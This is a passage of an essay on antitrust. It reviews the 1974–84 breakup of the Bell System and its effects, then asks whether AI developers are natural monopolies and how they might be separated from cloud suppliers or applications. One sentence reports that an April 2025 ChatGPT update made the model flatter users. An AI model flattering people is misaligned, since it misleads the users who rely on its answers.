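The Justice Department sued on November 20, 1974. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the Bell System then had more than 85% of local service, about 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the equipment market. Its revenue equaled 1.7% of national output, a larger share than Apple's in 2020.

MCI could not sell a call, and an equipment maker could not sell a switchboard, unless a local telephone company connected it. In most places that company belonged to AT&T, their competitor. AT&T could refuse the connection, delay it, degrade it or overcharge for it. The department also accused the local companies of buying from Western Electric when other manufacturers offered equipment that was better, or just as good and cheaper.

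Regulators held down Bell's local prices, so AT&T had to make any monopoly profit in long distance or equipment, which meant keeping competitors out. An unregulated owner of the local wires might have had little reason to exclude them, because it could have charged a monopoly price for access and let efficient competitors sell the calls. AT&T could also move costs from long distance and equipment onto local customers' bills. Watzinger and Schnitzer call Bell's incentive debatable, since the FCC was supposed to prevent such conduct.

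If regulators can't see enough to stop the abuse, the remedy is to remove the incentive for it. A local company that sells no long-distance calls gains nothing by favouring one long-distance carrier over another. The Congressional Research Service (1984) gives the same two aims for the breakup, which were to stop AT&T from subsidising competitive services with monopoly revenue and from using its control of the network to obstruct competitors.

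### Seven years in court

History of Computer Communications recounts that AT&T planned to challenge the lawsuit's legality, delay it and seek help from Congress. AT&T argued that the 1956 decree had already approved its structure. Disputes halted the exchange of evidence for more than 30 months.

Harold Greene inherited the case in June 1978, on his first day as a federal judge. He made both sides narrow their claims in a series of written statements, then agree on every fact they did not really dispute. That left 82 episodes to argue about. The trial began in January 1981. The government called almost 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250.

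William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, took charge of the case because his two superiors had withdrawn over conflicts of interest, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. Baxter believed that regulation had given Bell its reason to exclude competitors, and he promised to litigate "to the eyeballs".

AT&T had reasons to settle. In 1980 a jury had awarded MCI $1.8 billion, though an appeals court later threw out the amount. In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the government's case. If AT&T lost, it might have to give up Western Electric and Bell Labs as well. In *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture* (Baxter, Brown and colleagues), AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, calls giving up the local companies the "least worst" choice.

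The two sides announced a settlement on January 8, 1982. They had spent an estimated $365 million on the case, according to Bolling. They claimed that the deal merely modified the 1956 decree and so did not need the public review that the law requires for antitrust settlements. Greene called this claim "disingenuous" and invited comments, and more than 600 arrived.

Greene compared the deal with other remedies. Selling Western Electric and Bell Labs, much as the government had wanted in 1949, would have left AT&T in control of both local and long-distance service, where the evidence against it was strongest. It might also have damaged Bell Labs by cutting its links to a manufacturer and a network. Enforcing a list of banned practices would have required a large permanent staff, in effect a second FCC inside the court. He also thought AT&T would switch to new practices as he banned old ones.

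### Dividing the company

*Modification of Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982) required AT&T to hand its 22 local companies to its own shareholders within 18 months. The decree left the number of new companies open, and AT&T chose seven. AT&T did not have to find buyers, because its shareholders received one share in each new company for every ten AT&T shares they owned.

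| New company | Region | Planned assets | Telephone lines | Bought by or merged into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nynex | Northeast | $17.8 billion | 12.5 million | Verizon |
| Bell Atlantic | Mid-Atlantic | $17.3 billion | 13.7 million | Verizon |
| BellSouth | Southeast | $21.8 billion | 13.0 million | AT&T |
| Ameritech | Midwest | $17.0 billion | 14.0 million | AT&T |
| Southwestern Bell | Southwest | $15.9 billion | 9.8 million | AT&T, whose name it took |
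| US West | Mountain states and Northwest | $16.1 billion | 10.4 million | Lumen |
| Pacific Telesis | Far West | $16.6 billion | 10.4 million | AT&T |

The figures for assets and lines come from a planning table that Bolling published in 1983. AT&T's own assets fell from about $150 billion to $34 billion on January 1, 1984, and its workforce fell from about 1,009,000 to 373,000. AT&T kept the long-distance network, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The breakup also ended the 1956 restrictions on the company, so it could sell computers and no longer had to license its patents to everyone.

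Local and long-distance calls had shared buildings and switches for decades. The decree gave each shared facility to whichever used it more, AT&T or the local company, and let the other lease space. AT&T had to give the local companies priority research, manufacturing and other support until September 1987. Planners drew about 160 "exchange areas", each covering a metropolitan area or a group of towns. A local company could carry calls within an area but had to hand any call that crossed a boundary to a long-distance carrier.

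The local companies had to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's. They had to start by September 1984, cover a third of their lines by September 1985, and by September 1986 offer equal access at every exchange where a carrier asked for it, with exceptions for old or small exchanges. Customers could then choose a carrier once and reach it without dialling extra digits.

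Bell's engineers had built AT&T's switches and the local exchanges as one system, so AT&T's traffic was often cheaper to connect than other carriers' traffic. To keep prices equal, the decree required local companies to charge every carrier the same amount per unit of traffic until September 1991. It also treated any carrier within five miles of an AT&T switch as if it were at the switch.

### The bans and the judge

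Because the regional companies still had local monopolies, the decree barred them from selling long-distance calls between exchange areas, providing information services or making telephone equipment. Before he signed it, Greene insisted on changes that let them sell telephones made by others and gave them, rather than AT&T, the profitable Yellow Pages directories. He also barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years.

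A regional company could escape a ban by showing that there was no substantial possibility it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. Greene therefore spent years deciding which businesses telephone companies could enter. The Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the bans were still necessary, as Judge Stephen Williams notes in a 1993 appeal ruling. After the first report, the companies asked Greene to remove every ban. He kept the main ones in 1987, but lifted the ban on information services in 1991 after an appeals court told him to reconsider it.

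So a single judge oversaw the structure of a national industry until Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in 1996. This was awkward for a remedy meant to reduce supervision, although the bans were far easier to enforce than a rule against subtle favouritism would have been.

### The Defense Department's objection

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to the Attorney General in February 1981 that control of the country's strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network. In April his deputy asked Baxter to drop the lawsuit. Baxter answered at a press conference that he did not intend to drop it.

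The department made its case in a study that June. One company planned the network, set its technical standards and rerouted calls around damage. The department predicted that separate companies would stop planning together and that the long-term effect would be "lethal". The military had practical reasons to worry. The Strategic Air Command had circuits from its headquarters to every base where crews waited for launch orders. For decades it had needed to call only AT&T when a circuit failed, but after a split, several companies might own parts of the same circuit.

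AT&T offered the study as evidence in its own defence. Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, found that the Defense Department had taken almost all the technical content from AT&T and that nobody at the responsible agency seemed able to check it. The agency had also let AT&T comment on the draft and sent it a finished copy about a week before the Justice Department got one. Greene admitted the study because the Defense Department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. The military's fear was sincere, but the military relied on AT&T for the facts, as it had in 1953 when AT&T prepared the Defense Secretary's letter.

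The decree required the local companies to provide a "single point of contact" for national security and emergencies. Greene wanted to know who would pay for it, what resources it would have and whether it could give orders. Under AT&T's plan, the seven regional companies would jointly own a central organisation of almost 9,000 people, later named Bellcore. It would run an alert centre around the clock, and contracts would let it commit the local companies' staff and equipment in an emergency. Critics complained that such a large organisation would preserve AT&T's influence over its former companies.

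In September 1982 President Reagan created a committee of telecommunications executives to advise him on emergencies. It recommended a national coordinating centre, which opened in 1984 and brought the companies' staff together with government officials.

The predicted collapse did not happen. The best-known failure of the following years began inside AT&T in January 1990, when a fault in its switching software blocked about half its long-distance calls for nine hours. Some customers got through by dialling a competitor's code. Nobody tested whether the divided network would have survived a war, but the outage shows that a single integrated network can fail all at once, a risk to weigh against the difficulty of coordinating several companies.

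### Long-distance and local prices

Long-distance rates fell by roughly half after inflation between 1984 and 1992, although a Justice Department spokesperson had declined to promise, when the suit was filed, that winning it would lower rates. By the FCC's count, AT&T's share of long-distance companies' revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to just over half in 1995. AT&T's own estimate of its 1981 share was about 77%, so the size of the decline depends on how the market is defined.

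Competition explains only part of the fall in prices, and it seems to have contributed less than its supporters claimed. Most of the fall probably came from cuts in access charges, which long-distance companies pay local companies for starting and finishing each call. The FCC cut these charges from about 17 cents a minute in 1984 to about 7 cents in 1992, so a carrier could lower its price by about 10 cents a minute without losing any profit. William Taylor and Lester Taylor argued in 1993 that the cuts accounted for the whole decline in rates. Robert Hall, in a study that MCI paid for, found that prices had fallen even after he subtracted access charges. Paul MacAvoy later argued that AT&T, MCI and Sprint, the third large carrier, had settled comfortably into matching one another's prices.

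Local customers paid for part of those cuts. Long-distance calls had subsidised local service, and the FCC moved some of that cost to a fixed monthly charge on every line. In July 1983 it planned to charge households $2 a month in 1984, rising to $4 in 1986. After protests in Congress, the charge started at $1 in 1985 and reached $3.50 in 1989. The average household's monthly bill for local service, including this charge, rose from about $13 in 1984 to about $20 in 1995, roughly in line with inflation.

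People who made many long-distance calls gained, while those who made few often paid more. But the share of households with a telephone rose from about 91% to 94%, so the warnings that poorer people would lose their service were mostly wrong.

The FCC could have cut the subsidy from long-distance to local service without a breakup. But as long as AT&T owned both the long-distance network and the local companies, the subsidy was an internal division of revenue. The decree replaced it with charges that every long-distance carrier paid, and these were harder to defend because they were published.

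### Equipment and inventions

The results are clearer for equipment. In 1982 the Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric, and by 1986 that share had fallen to 58%, according to figures that Watzinger and Schnitzer cite. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

To see whether invention increased too, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared American inventors' patents in 232 technology groups where Bell had been active before the lawsuit with those in similar groups where it had not. Patenting had followed almost the same path in both sets since 1970, but after 1982 it grew 19% more in Bell's fields (with a margin of error from 7% to 31%), or 1,065 extra patents a year. Patents also covered a wider range of technical approaches.

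Companies that already held patents produced 63% of the increase, whereas newcomers had responded most to the 1956 decree. By 1984 experienced manufacturers were ready to sell telephone equipment to the local companies as soon as those companies could choose their suppliers.

Telecommunications companies raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, which suggests that the rise in patents reflected more research effort, not just companies protecting more of their ideas because they faced more competition. Patents still rose by 16% when software and data patents, which new rules might have encouraged, are left out.

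Some doubts remain about the study's findings. Optical fibre, digital switching and mobile telephones were all advancing in the 1980s, and fields in which Bell had worked may have had more to gain from them than the comparison fields did. Companies may also have moved engineers out of the comparison fields, which would exaggerate the net increase. Because the decree imposed equal access at the same time as the split, the study measures their combined effect.

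Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T*, argue that Bell had held inventions back. Their best example is the answering machine, which Bell Labs developed in 1934 and management kept secret because it feared people would make fewer calls. They also say mobile telephones reached Americans only after the breakup. That example is weaker, because the first commercial service opened in Chicago in October 1983, before the split took effect, and the FCC had spent more than a decade deciding how to allocate the radio frequencies.

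### What happened to Bell Labs

Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a stand-in for an undivided Bell by combining the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric in proportions that matched Bell's record before 1982. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the stand-in, a drop of 24%, but about 16 more a year that ranked in the top tenth for later citations. This estimate may somewhat exaggerate the loss, since the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T, which could have encouraged IBM to invent more.

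Those figures end in 1990, and the worst came later. AT&T's equipment business had trouble selling to telephone companies that competed with AT&T for calls, so in 1996 AT&T spun it off as a new company, Lucent, which included most of Bell Labs. This was close to what the Justice Department had demanded in 1949. Lucent's sales collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia bought the combined business ten years later. Bell Labs still exists, but it is much smaller and has largely given up basic physics.

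The breakup was partly to blame for the decline of Bell Labs because it ended the income from local telephone bills that had paid for long-term research. But it did not cause Lucent's bad loans to customers or the crash of 2000, and other large American companies that faced no antitrust case also cut back their central laboratories.

AT&T benefited little from the freedom it had gained by giving up its local companies. It bought the computer maker NCR for about $7.4 billion in 1991, lost heavily on it, and spun it off five years later.

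### The 1996 Act and the return of large companies

The 1996 Act ended the decree. A regional company could sell long-distance service to its own local customers once it passed a 14-point test showing it had opened its network to competitors. Bell Atlantic was the first to pass, in New York in December 1999. The Act also made the established local companies lease parts of their networks to newcomers.

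Congress hoped the regional companies would compete in one another's territory, but they mostly merged instead. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. Meanwhile, the local companies fought the leasing rules in court, and after a 2004 ruling the FCC dropped the most important of them. AT&T, which had relied on leased lines to sell local service, stopped looking for new household customers that summer. SBC bought AT&T the next year, took its name, and bought BellSouth in 2006. Bell Atlantic had merged with Nynex and the independent company GTE to form Verizon, which bought MCI.

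Critics can fairly say that the breakup created seven local monopolies, sheltered them from one another for 12 years and then let two companies absorb most of the industry. But today's AT&T does not have the power of the old one. It does not make its own equipment, and most households can also get telephone service from a cable company or over a mobile network, though the breakup did not create those alternatives to the local wire.

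Some of the original criticisms did not hold up either. In a retrospective in Competition Policy International, someone who helped file the suit concedes that customers were confused for a while and that many did not want a choice, but notes that shareholders did not suffer the losses opponents had predicted.

### Did access rules do more than the split?

Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston, economists at Brookings, argued in 2003 that regulators could have brought competition to long distance by ordering equal access, without breaking up AT&T. Canada took roughly that approach in 1992, when its regulator required the telephone companies to connect competing long-distance carriers on equal terms but let Bell Canada keep its local network. Competitors entered the market and prices fell.

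Canada started late, however, after manufacturers had developed the necessary switches for the American market, and its officials could copy American rules. The United States had tried access rules without breaking up AT&T in the 1970s, and AT&T resisted them for a decade. The country tried such rules again after 1996, and the local telephone companies weakened them within eight years.

Equal access seems to have been the part of the decree that customers noticed. Without it, MCI's callers would still have had to dial 22 digits after the split, at least for a while. The split made the access rules easier to enforce, because the companies that had to obey them no longer gained from breaking them. It did more for competition in equipment, because no rule had ever got Bell's local companies to buy widely from Western Electric's competitors.

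Schnitzer and Watzinger would apply the lesson only where a dominant company controls something its competitors need and those competitors are ready to enter the market. They warn that a breakup can be very costly and recommend one only if less costly measures would not work.

### Nine years from complaint to breakup

The breakup took effect a little over nine years after the government filed its complaint. Reaching a settlement took seven of those years, and planning and carrying out the division of the largest company in the country took less than two.

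The delay did not spoil the remedy, because the industry's basic structure had not changed. In 1984 a long-distance company still needed the same local wires as in 1974. Delay has mattered more in antitrust cases about software. In 2022 Watzinger and Schnitzer noted that breakups were under discussion in two pending lawsuits, against Google and Facebook. A judge found that Google held an illegal monopoly but in September 2025, almost five years after the first complaint, declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. That November another judge ruled for Facebook's owner, Meta, because TikTok had changed the market.

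AI has changed faster still. If a case as long as AT&T's ended in October 2026, it would have begun in August 2017, less than three months after Google's researchers published the transformer design. The government could not have sued Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, and OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory with almost nothing to sell.

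## Whether AI companies are natural monopolies, and where they could be divided

AT&T told the court that it was a natural monopoly, and economists never settled whether it was. The same dispute has begun over AI developers, and the case for breaking one up depends partly on whether it is a natural monopoly.

### The case for expecting few winners

Tejas Narechania, a law professor, applied the idea of natural monopoly to AI in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Because a developer pays for training once and little for each query, its average cost per query falls as more people use the model. He and Ganesh Sitaraman later extended the argument in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They expect that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few general models will remain for each kind of use, such as text or images.

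Their other argument is that user data favors the first company on the market, which learns what customers ask before any rival does. Better answers then attract more customers, who supply more data. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, work out when this loop would produce a single winner. In their mathematical model, equal competitors can coexist if data goes stale fast enough relative to how much the companies learn from it. Otherwise, a small lead grows until one company has the whole market.

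In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe current competition as fierce but warn that economies of scale and scope could later tip the market toward concentration.

### Cheap followers

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that being first is expensive but being slightly behind is cheap. One of their reasons is that models improve slowly with scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much compute cuts the error by only about 11%, so a company with a tenth of the leader's chips is not far behind on this measure. But a small difference in prediction error may decide whether a model can finish a difficult task.

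Their other reason is that training methods keep improving. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway whose construction cost halves every eight months. They concede that a second line would be wasteful but argue that the waste would soon be trivial.

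The comparison works for a single model but not for a company that has to keep up with the leader. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. On these two estimates, a follower that stays a year behind pays about 15% of what the leader pays now, and one six months behind pays about 38%. Both followers' costs rise as the leader spends more.

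Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. V3 was clearly better than GPT-4, but it came out 21 months later, in December 2024. The $5 million also leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that anyone can now copy the method. That is true of V3, but a company that wants to match the next frontier model has to do more research or wait for others to do it.

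### Training without user data

Goldstein and Salib also think the argument from user data is out of date. Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires good problems and realistic virtual environments, which a company's engineers build. Too much training on what users like can even do harm, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made ChatGPT flatter people.

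They go too far in calling user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, which suggests it expected them to be useful. The environments are a fixed cost, since a developer must build them regardless of how many customers it has. The change in training methods therefore weakens the argument for natural monopoly based on user data but strengthens the one based on fixed costs.

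### Market power as a reward

Even if AI did become a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would leave it alone for now. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize. A company invests in an invention because it hopes to earn unusually high profits until a competitor overtakes it. It invests less if it has no competitors to stay ahead of, or so many that it can't recover its investment. Goldstein and Salib think today's AI market may be close to the best level of competition, because the few leaders can charge more for a while before cheaper models catch up.

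The Bell precedent applies only in part. Invention in Bell's fields increased after the breakup, so a secure monopoly was evidently not the best incentive to invent. But AT&T had held its position for decades, whereas an AI developer may hold a lead for only months. Bell's history therefore offers little evidence of how short a lead can become before companies stop paying for frontier training.

### The cost test with AI's figures

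An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm could serve all the customers for less than two firms could. Goldstein and Salib address a different question, whether training costs keep competitors out. They conclude that these costs do not, using a hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion on training and about $5 billion on running the model, and takes in more than $10 billion.

A single firm spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering queries, for a total of $6 billion. Two firms that each train an equally good model and share the customers spend $2 billion on training and the same $5 billion on queries, which is a sixth more in total. How they divide the customers doesn't change the total as long as each query costs the same. Four firms would spend $9 billion, 50% more than one firm.

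On these figures, AI meets the test for a natural monopoly, because one firm could serve the market more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib have shown that customers can afford the duplicated fixed costs of competing firms, which is a useful result but not the one their title claims. In a passage they quote, Narechania had said much the same about software in general, writing that such markets may be natural monopolies in which competition still wastes little, because the fixed costs are modest in absolute terms.

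The amount of duplication depends on how large training costs are relative to running costs.

| Assumption | Training | Running | One firm | Two firms | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's figures | $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
| Reported projection for OpenAI, 2024 | $3 billion | $4 billion | $7 billion | $10 billion | 43% |
| Ten times the training cost | $10 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | 67% |
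| Ten times both costs | $10 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion | $70 billion | 17% |

The OpenAI figures come from a July 2024 report by DatacenterDynamics that Goldstein and Salib cite. They are higher for training because a developer pays for many experiments and failed runs as well as the final one. An unsourced estimate in Townhall says leading developers use less than 40% of their compute to serve customers. If that is right, and a rival would have to repeat all the other computing, a second firm would raise total compute costs by more than 60%.

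A $10 billion training run is plausible. Grogan recalls that Amodei predicted in April 2024 that runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. OpenAI has since broken the trend at least once, since GPT-5 reportedly used less compute in the first stage of training than GPT-4.5. If training cost $10 billion and running costs stayed at $5 billion, a market worth a little over $10 billion could not support even one such developer. In Goldstein and Salib's example, a second firm would pay for itself if competition cut running costs by a fifth. With training at $10 billion, even cutting running costs to zero would not cover the cost of a second training run.

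The result of the test could reverse if large companies had higher running costs per query, for instance because they had to build where electricity is expensive. In the first example, the two smaller firms would together need to spend $1 billion less on running their models than the single company. The result could also reverse if customers wanted different models. Someone who prefers Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics needs both, and a single owner would also have to train both.

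Published weights change the calculation more, because two companies running the same open model don't have to repeat the training. Together they spend $6 billion, no more than one company would. Running an existing model is therefore probably not a natural monopoly, but training may be, at least for models that customers regard as interchangeable.

### What the market looks like in 2026

The lead in AI changes often, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model in the past few years. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis scored models from Anthropic and OpenAI equally, at 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. AT&T never faced this kind of competition for first place. Still, the lead could change this often in an industry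 with room for only three or four companies.

Open-weight models trail the leading models. Epoch AI put their lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. In September 2026, Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points on the same index for its new open model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. That is almost 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5. Points do not convert neatly into months, but this gap is larger than the "slightly behind" on which Goldstein and Salib rely.

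Prices have fallen, though less steeply than Zhang and Zhang suggest. They compare OpenAI's o3, at $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) in January 2025, with the better GPT-5, at $1.25 that August. But OpenAI released o3 in April and cut its price to $2 in June. Most of the fall therefore came from a price cut on an existing model, which is, if anything, better evidence of competition. Zhang and Zhang add that when prices fall, customers build applications that use models much more heavily. Running costs would then grow relative to training costs, so it would be less wasteful for a second developer to duplicate the training.

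Revenue is concentrated among a few companies. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) gives Anthropic 32% of business use of models through APIs, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Antitrust officials measure concentration by adding the squares of all the market shares. These three companies contribute 2,049, which already exceeds the 1,800 at which American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. The shares match those in a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so they are dated and come from an interested source. Anthropic's share rose to 32% from about 12% in 2023, a gain that no competitor of Bell's could have matched.

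Customers have not left the leading companies for free models either. When Grogan said in March 2026 that open models had turned frontier training into a commodity, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $30 billion. By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (August 2026). Many businesses evidently pay extra for the best model, so cheaper competitors limit the leaders' prices less than one might expect.

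The largest sums go into data centres. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion this year, Fortune reported in July (*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). OpenAI and Anthropic could enter the business without such sums because they rented computers from data-centre owners. Those owners also invested in them, which raises the question of whether a court could separate the AI developers from the companies that supply their computers.

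### Looking for a boundary like the local exchange

In *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, the lawyer Tyler McNish argues that to decide what to separate, regulators should look for natural monopolies among a company's assets rather than label the whole company one. To qualify, an asset must have lasting economies of scale, vary little between versions, be separable from the rest of the business, have looked like a monopoly for years, and matter enough to society to justify regulation.

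The Bell System's local wires met all of these conditions. The wires were much alike, and engineers could identify where the local exchange ended and the long-distance network began. William Baxter split the system at that boundary and left the local monopolies under regulation. McNish would do the reverse with today's unregulated technology companies, separating the monopoly asset and placing it under a utility commission. His preferred candidate is Google's index of the web, which has about 45 billion pages, compared with 7 billion in Microsoft's. A frontier model would be a poor candidate because models differ and none has led for long.

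In AI, a company might own neighbouring stages in three places.

| Boundary | Who is on both sides | What makes a cut difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres | They compete with Nvidia by doing so |
| Cloud and model | Google owns both; Microsoft and Amazon hold stakes in developers | Developers need the money and the computers |
| Model and application | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | New models take over what applications did |

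The boundary between chips and cloud is the least promising place for a split. Narechania and Sitaraman cite estimates that Nvidia had 80–95% of the market for AI graphics chips. Barring cloud companies from designing chips would remove some of Nvidia's few competitors.

### Between cloud and model

In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies obtained equity, a share of revenue and, in some cases, exclusive rights or a say in decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. They did not find that the deals broke the law.

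These ties have since become more valuable. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion, and can use OpenAI's technology until 2032. Emails from a court case show that Microsoft invested partly for defensive reasons. Its chief technology officer feared that OpenAI would "ditch Azure for AWS", meaning leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's. Sharma wants regulators to unwind these holdings so that the companies compete and one firm's failure does not drag down the others.

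Separating AI developers from the companies that supply their computing would be technically the simplest division. A developer can train models on computers rented from several suppliers, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon could sell their shares in AI developers without dividing any buildings, as AT&T gave up its stake in Western Union in 1913. Google would be harder to divide because its engineers design its chips, data centres and models together.

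Separating AI developers from cloud companies would deprive the developers of their richest backers. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024, and outside investors might have asked for better terms or declined to invest. A ban on future stakes would also have to cover Nvidia, which joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026. Separation would not reduce the cloud companies' power over prices. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Amazon earned margins of about 30% on cloud services and that some customers would not switch suppliers even for a 20% discount.

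### Between model and application

The Justice Department's case against Bell has its closest parallel one stage further along, where a model company competes with outside developers who depend on it. Besanson's model shows when such a company would gain by giving the outsiders worse service, such as slower answers or lower limits on use. It does so if

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the company gains when users move to its own application. It rises with the share of an application's quality that comes from the model (α) and with the company's profit margin on its own application (m). S is that application's market share, and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the income the company loses when rivals leave. It depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a rival enters (ρ), how strongly entry responds to the quality of service (η), and the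 present quality (q).

As with AT&T, a company's incentives depend on how it makes its money. An AI company has less reason to mistreat the customers who buy access to its models if it earns most of its money from that access than if it earns most of it from its own applications. Besanson reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and outside developers, while ChatGPT accounts for about 66% of OpenAI's.

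Besanson's numerical results deserve less trust. He puts the gap between Google's service to itself and to rivals at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but his formula gives at most 0.08 with the values he lists for Google. His estimate that discrimination costs the public about $66 billion a year depends on an assumed loss per user and on such gaps, which he says nobody has systematically measured in practice.

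At least one developer has cut off a customer that was about to join a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a programming tool, after reports that OpenAI was buying the company. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic also sells its own programming assistant, Claude Code.

Separating models from applications, as in the Bell breakup, would remove an AI company's motive to favor its own applications, but it would require a stable line between the two. Zhang and Zhang argue that there isn't one, because general models take over work that applications used to add, such as planning a task in steps, as they improve. A court that drew the line in 2023 might have put web search, memory and running code on the application side, but developers now train models to use all three. By contrast, the boundary of the local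 telephone exchange hardly changed while Judge Harold Greene enforced the restrictions on the Bell companies.

The split would also take away the main customer-facing business of companies that still need outside money. Besanson calls structural separation a "last resort" because it would destroy the savings from running the two stages together.

### Why a court cannot split a model as it split Bell

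The 22 local Bell companies already had their own wires, buildings, staff and customers, so a telephone company in Ohio could go on serving Ohio after it left AT&T. An AI model can't be divided this way, because training spreads what it learns across billions of weights, and no portion of them contains what half of the customers need.

Some models, such as DeepSeek's V3, use only part of their weights at a time. V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word). A court could not give the parts to separate owners as independent small models, because the combination in use changes from token to token and the parts share some layers.

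A court could instead copy the whole model and give one copy to each new company. That would be cheap and would immediately create two equal competitors. They would then have to divide the researchers and the computers, and each would have to pay for its own next model. Because their first products would be identical, price competition could leave neither with much money to develop another. If the model was dangerous, there would also be two sets of weights to guard.

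Splitting a company's computers would do limited damage to capability. Under the 2020 scaling result, halving the compute for a training run raises the prediction error by less than 4%. The loss would matter more if foreign rivals kept their clusters whole, because the company's successors would have to compete with models trained on them.

### Utility rules without a split

Utility law has milder tools, such as non-discrimination rules, which require a company to treat outsiders as it treats its own business. Besanson proposes that auditors send the same request through an AI company's own application and through the access it gives outsiders, then compare speed, errors and limits. Small differences would be lawful, partly because the two routes are never identical. For example, a chatbot may add its own instructions and search tools before the question reaches the model.

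McNish objects that such a rule penalizes openness. A company that has never sold access has no customers to discriminate against, so it could avoid the rule by keeping its best model for itself. Restricted releases are another difficulty. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about a dozen partners, including its competitors Google and Microsoft, early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Besanson would allow such a release if the developer published its reasons, admitted competitors with a legitimate need and set conditions for wider release.

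Interconnection matters less for AI than it did for telephones, because users of Claude do not need to reach users of ChatGPT. A rule could still help people take their chat history to a competitor, or let programmers change models without rewriting their software. Companies already do some of this voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, adopted Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools in March 2025. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar whom McNish cites, warns that requiring too much compatibility can make products more alike and remove a reason to compete.

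Price control would be the hardest to adapt. Regulators let Bell recover the cost of a telephone cable over decades, but a model may lose most of its value within a year. If a regulator let a developer write off a $1 billion training run in one year, customers would pay the full $1 billion that year, plus a return. If the write-off were spread over four years, they would pay $250 million a year plus a return, mostly for a model that few people still wanted. Goldstein and Salib object more broadly that nobody, including experts and officials, can predict which research will succeed, so many companies should make their own bets.

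McNish defends price control where the asset is simple and slow to change. He thinks lighter rules lead back to it anyway, since a regulator that orders a company to share something must soon decide what the company can charge. His argument suits data centres better than models. Data centre owners sell a fairly standard service, computing time, and a regulator could at least inspect the buildings and the bills. The danger is that the owners would overbuild, for the reason Averch and Johnson gave.

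AI companies could also own a training cluster jointly. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that owned the terminals and bridges at St. Louis to admit competitors as co-owners on fair terms. AI companies would still argue over the price of a share, and competitors who run a cluster together may stop competing.

### The courts and Google

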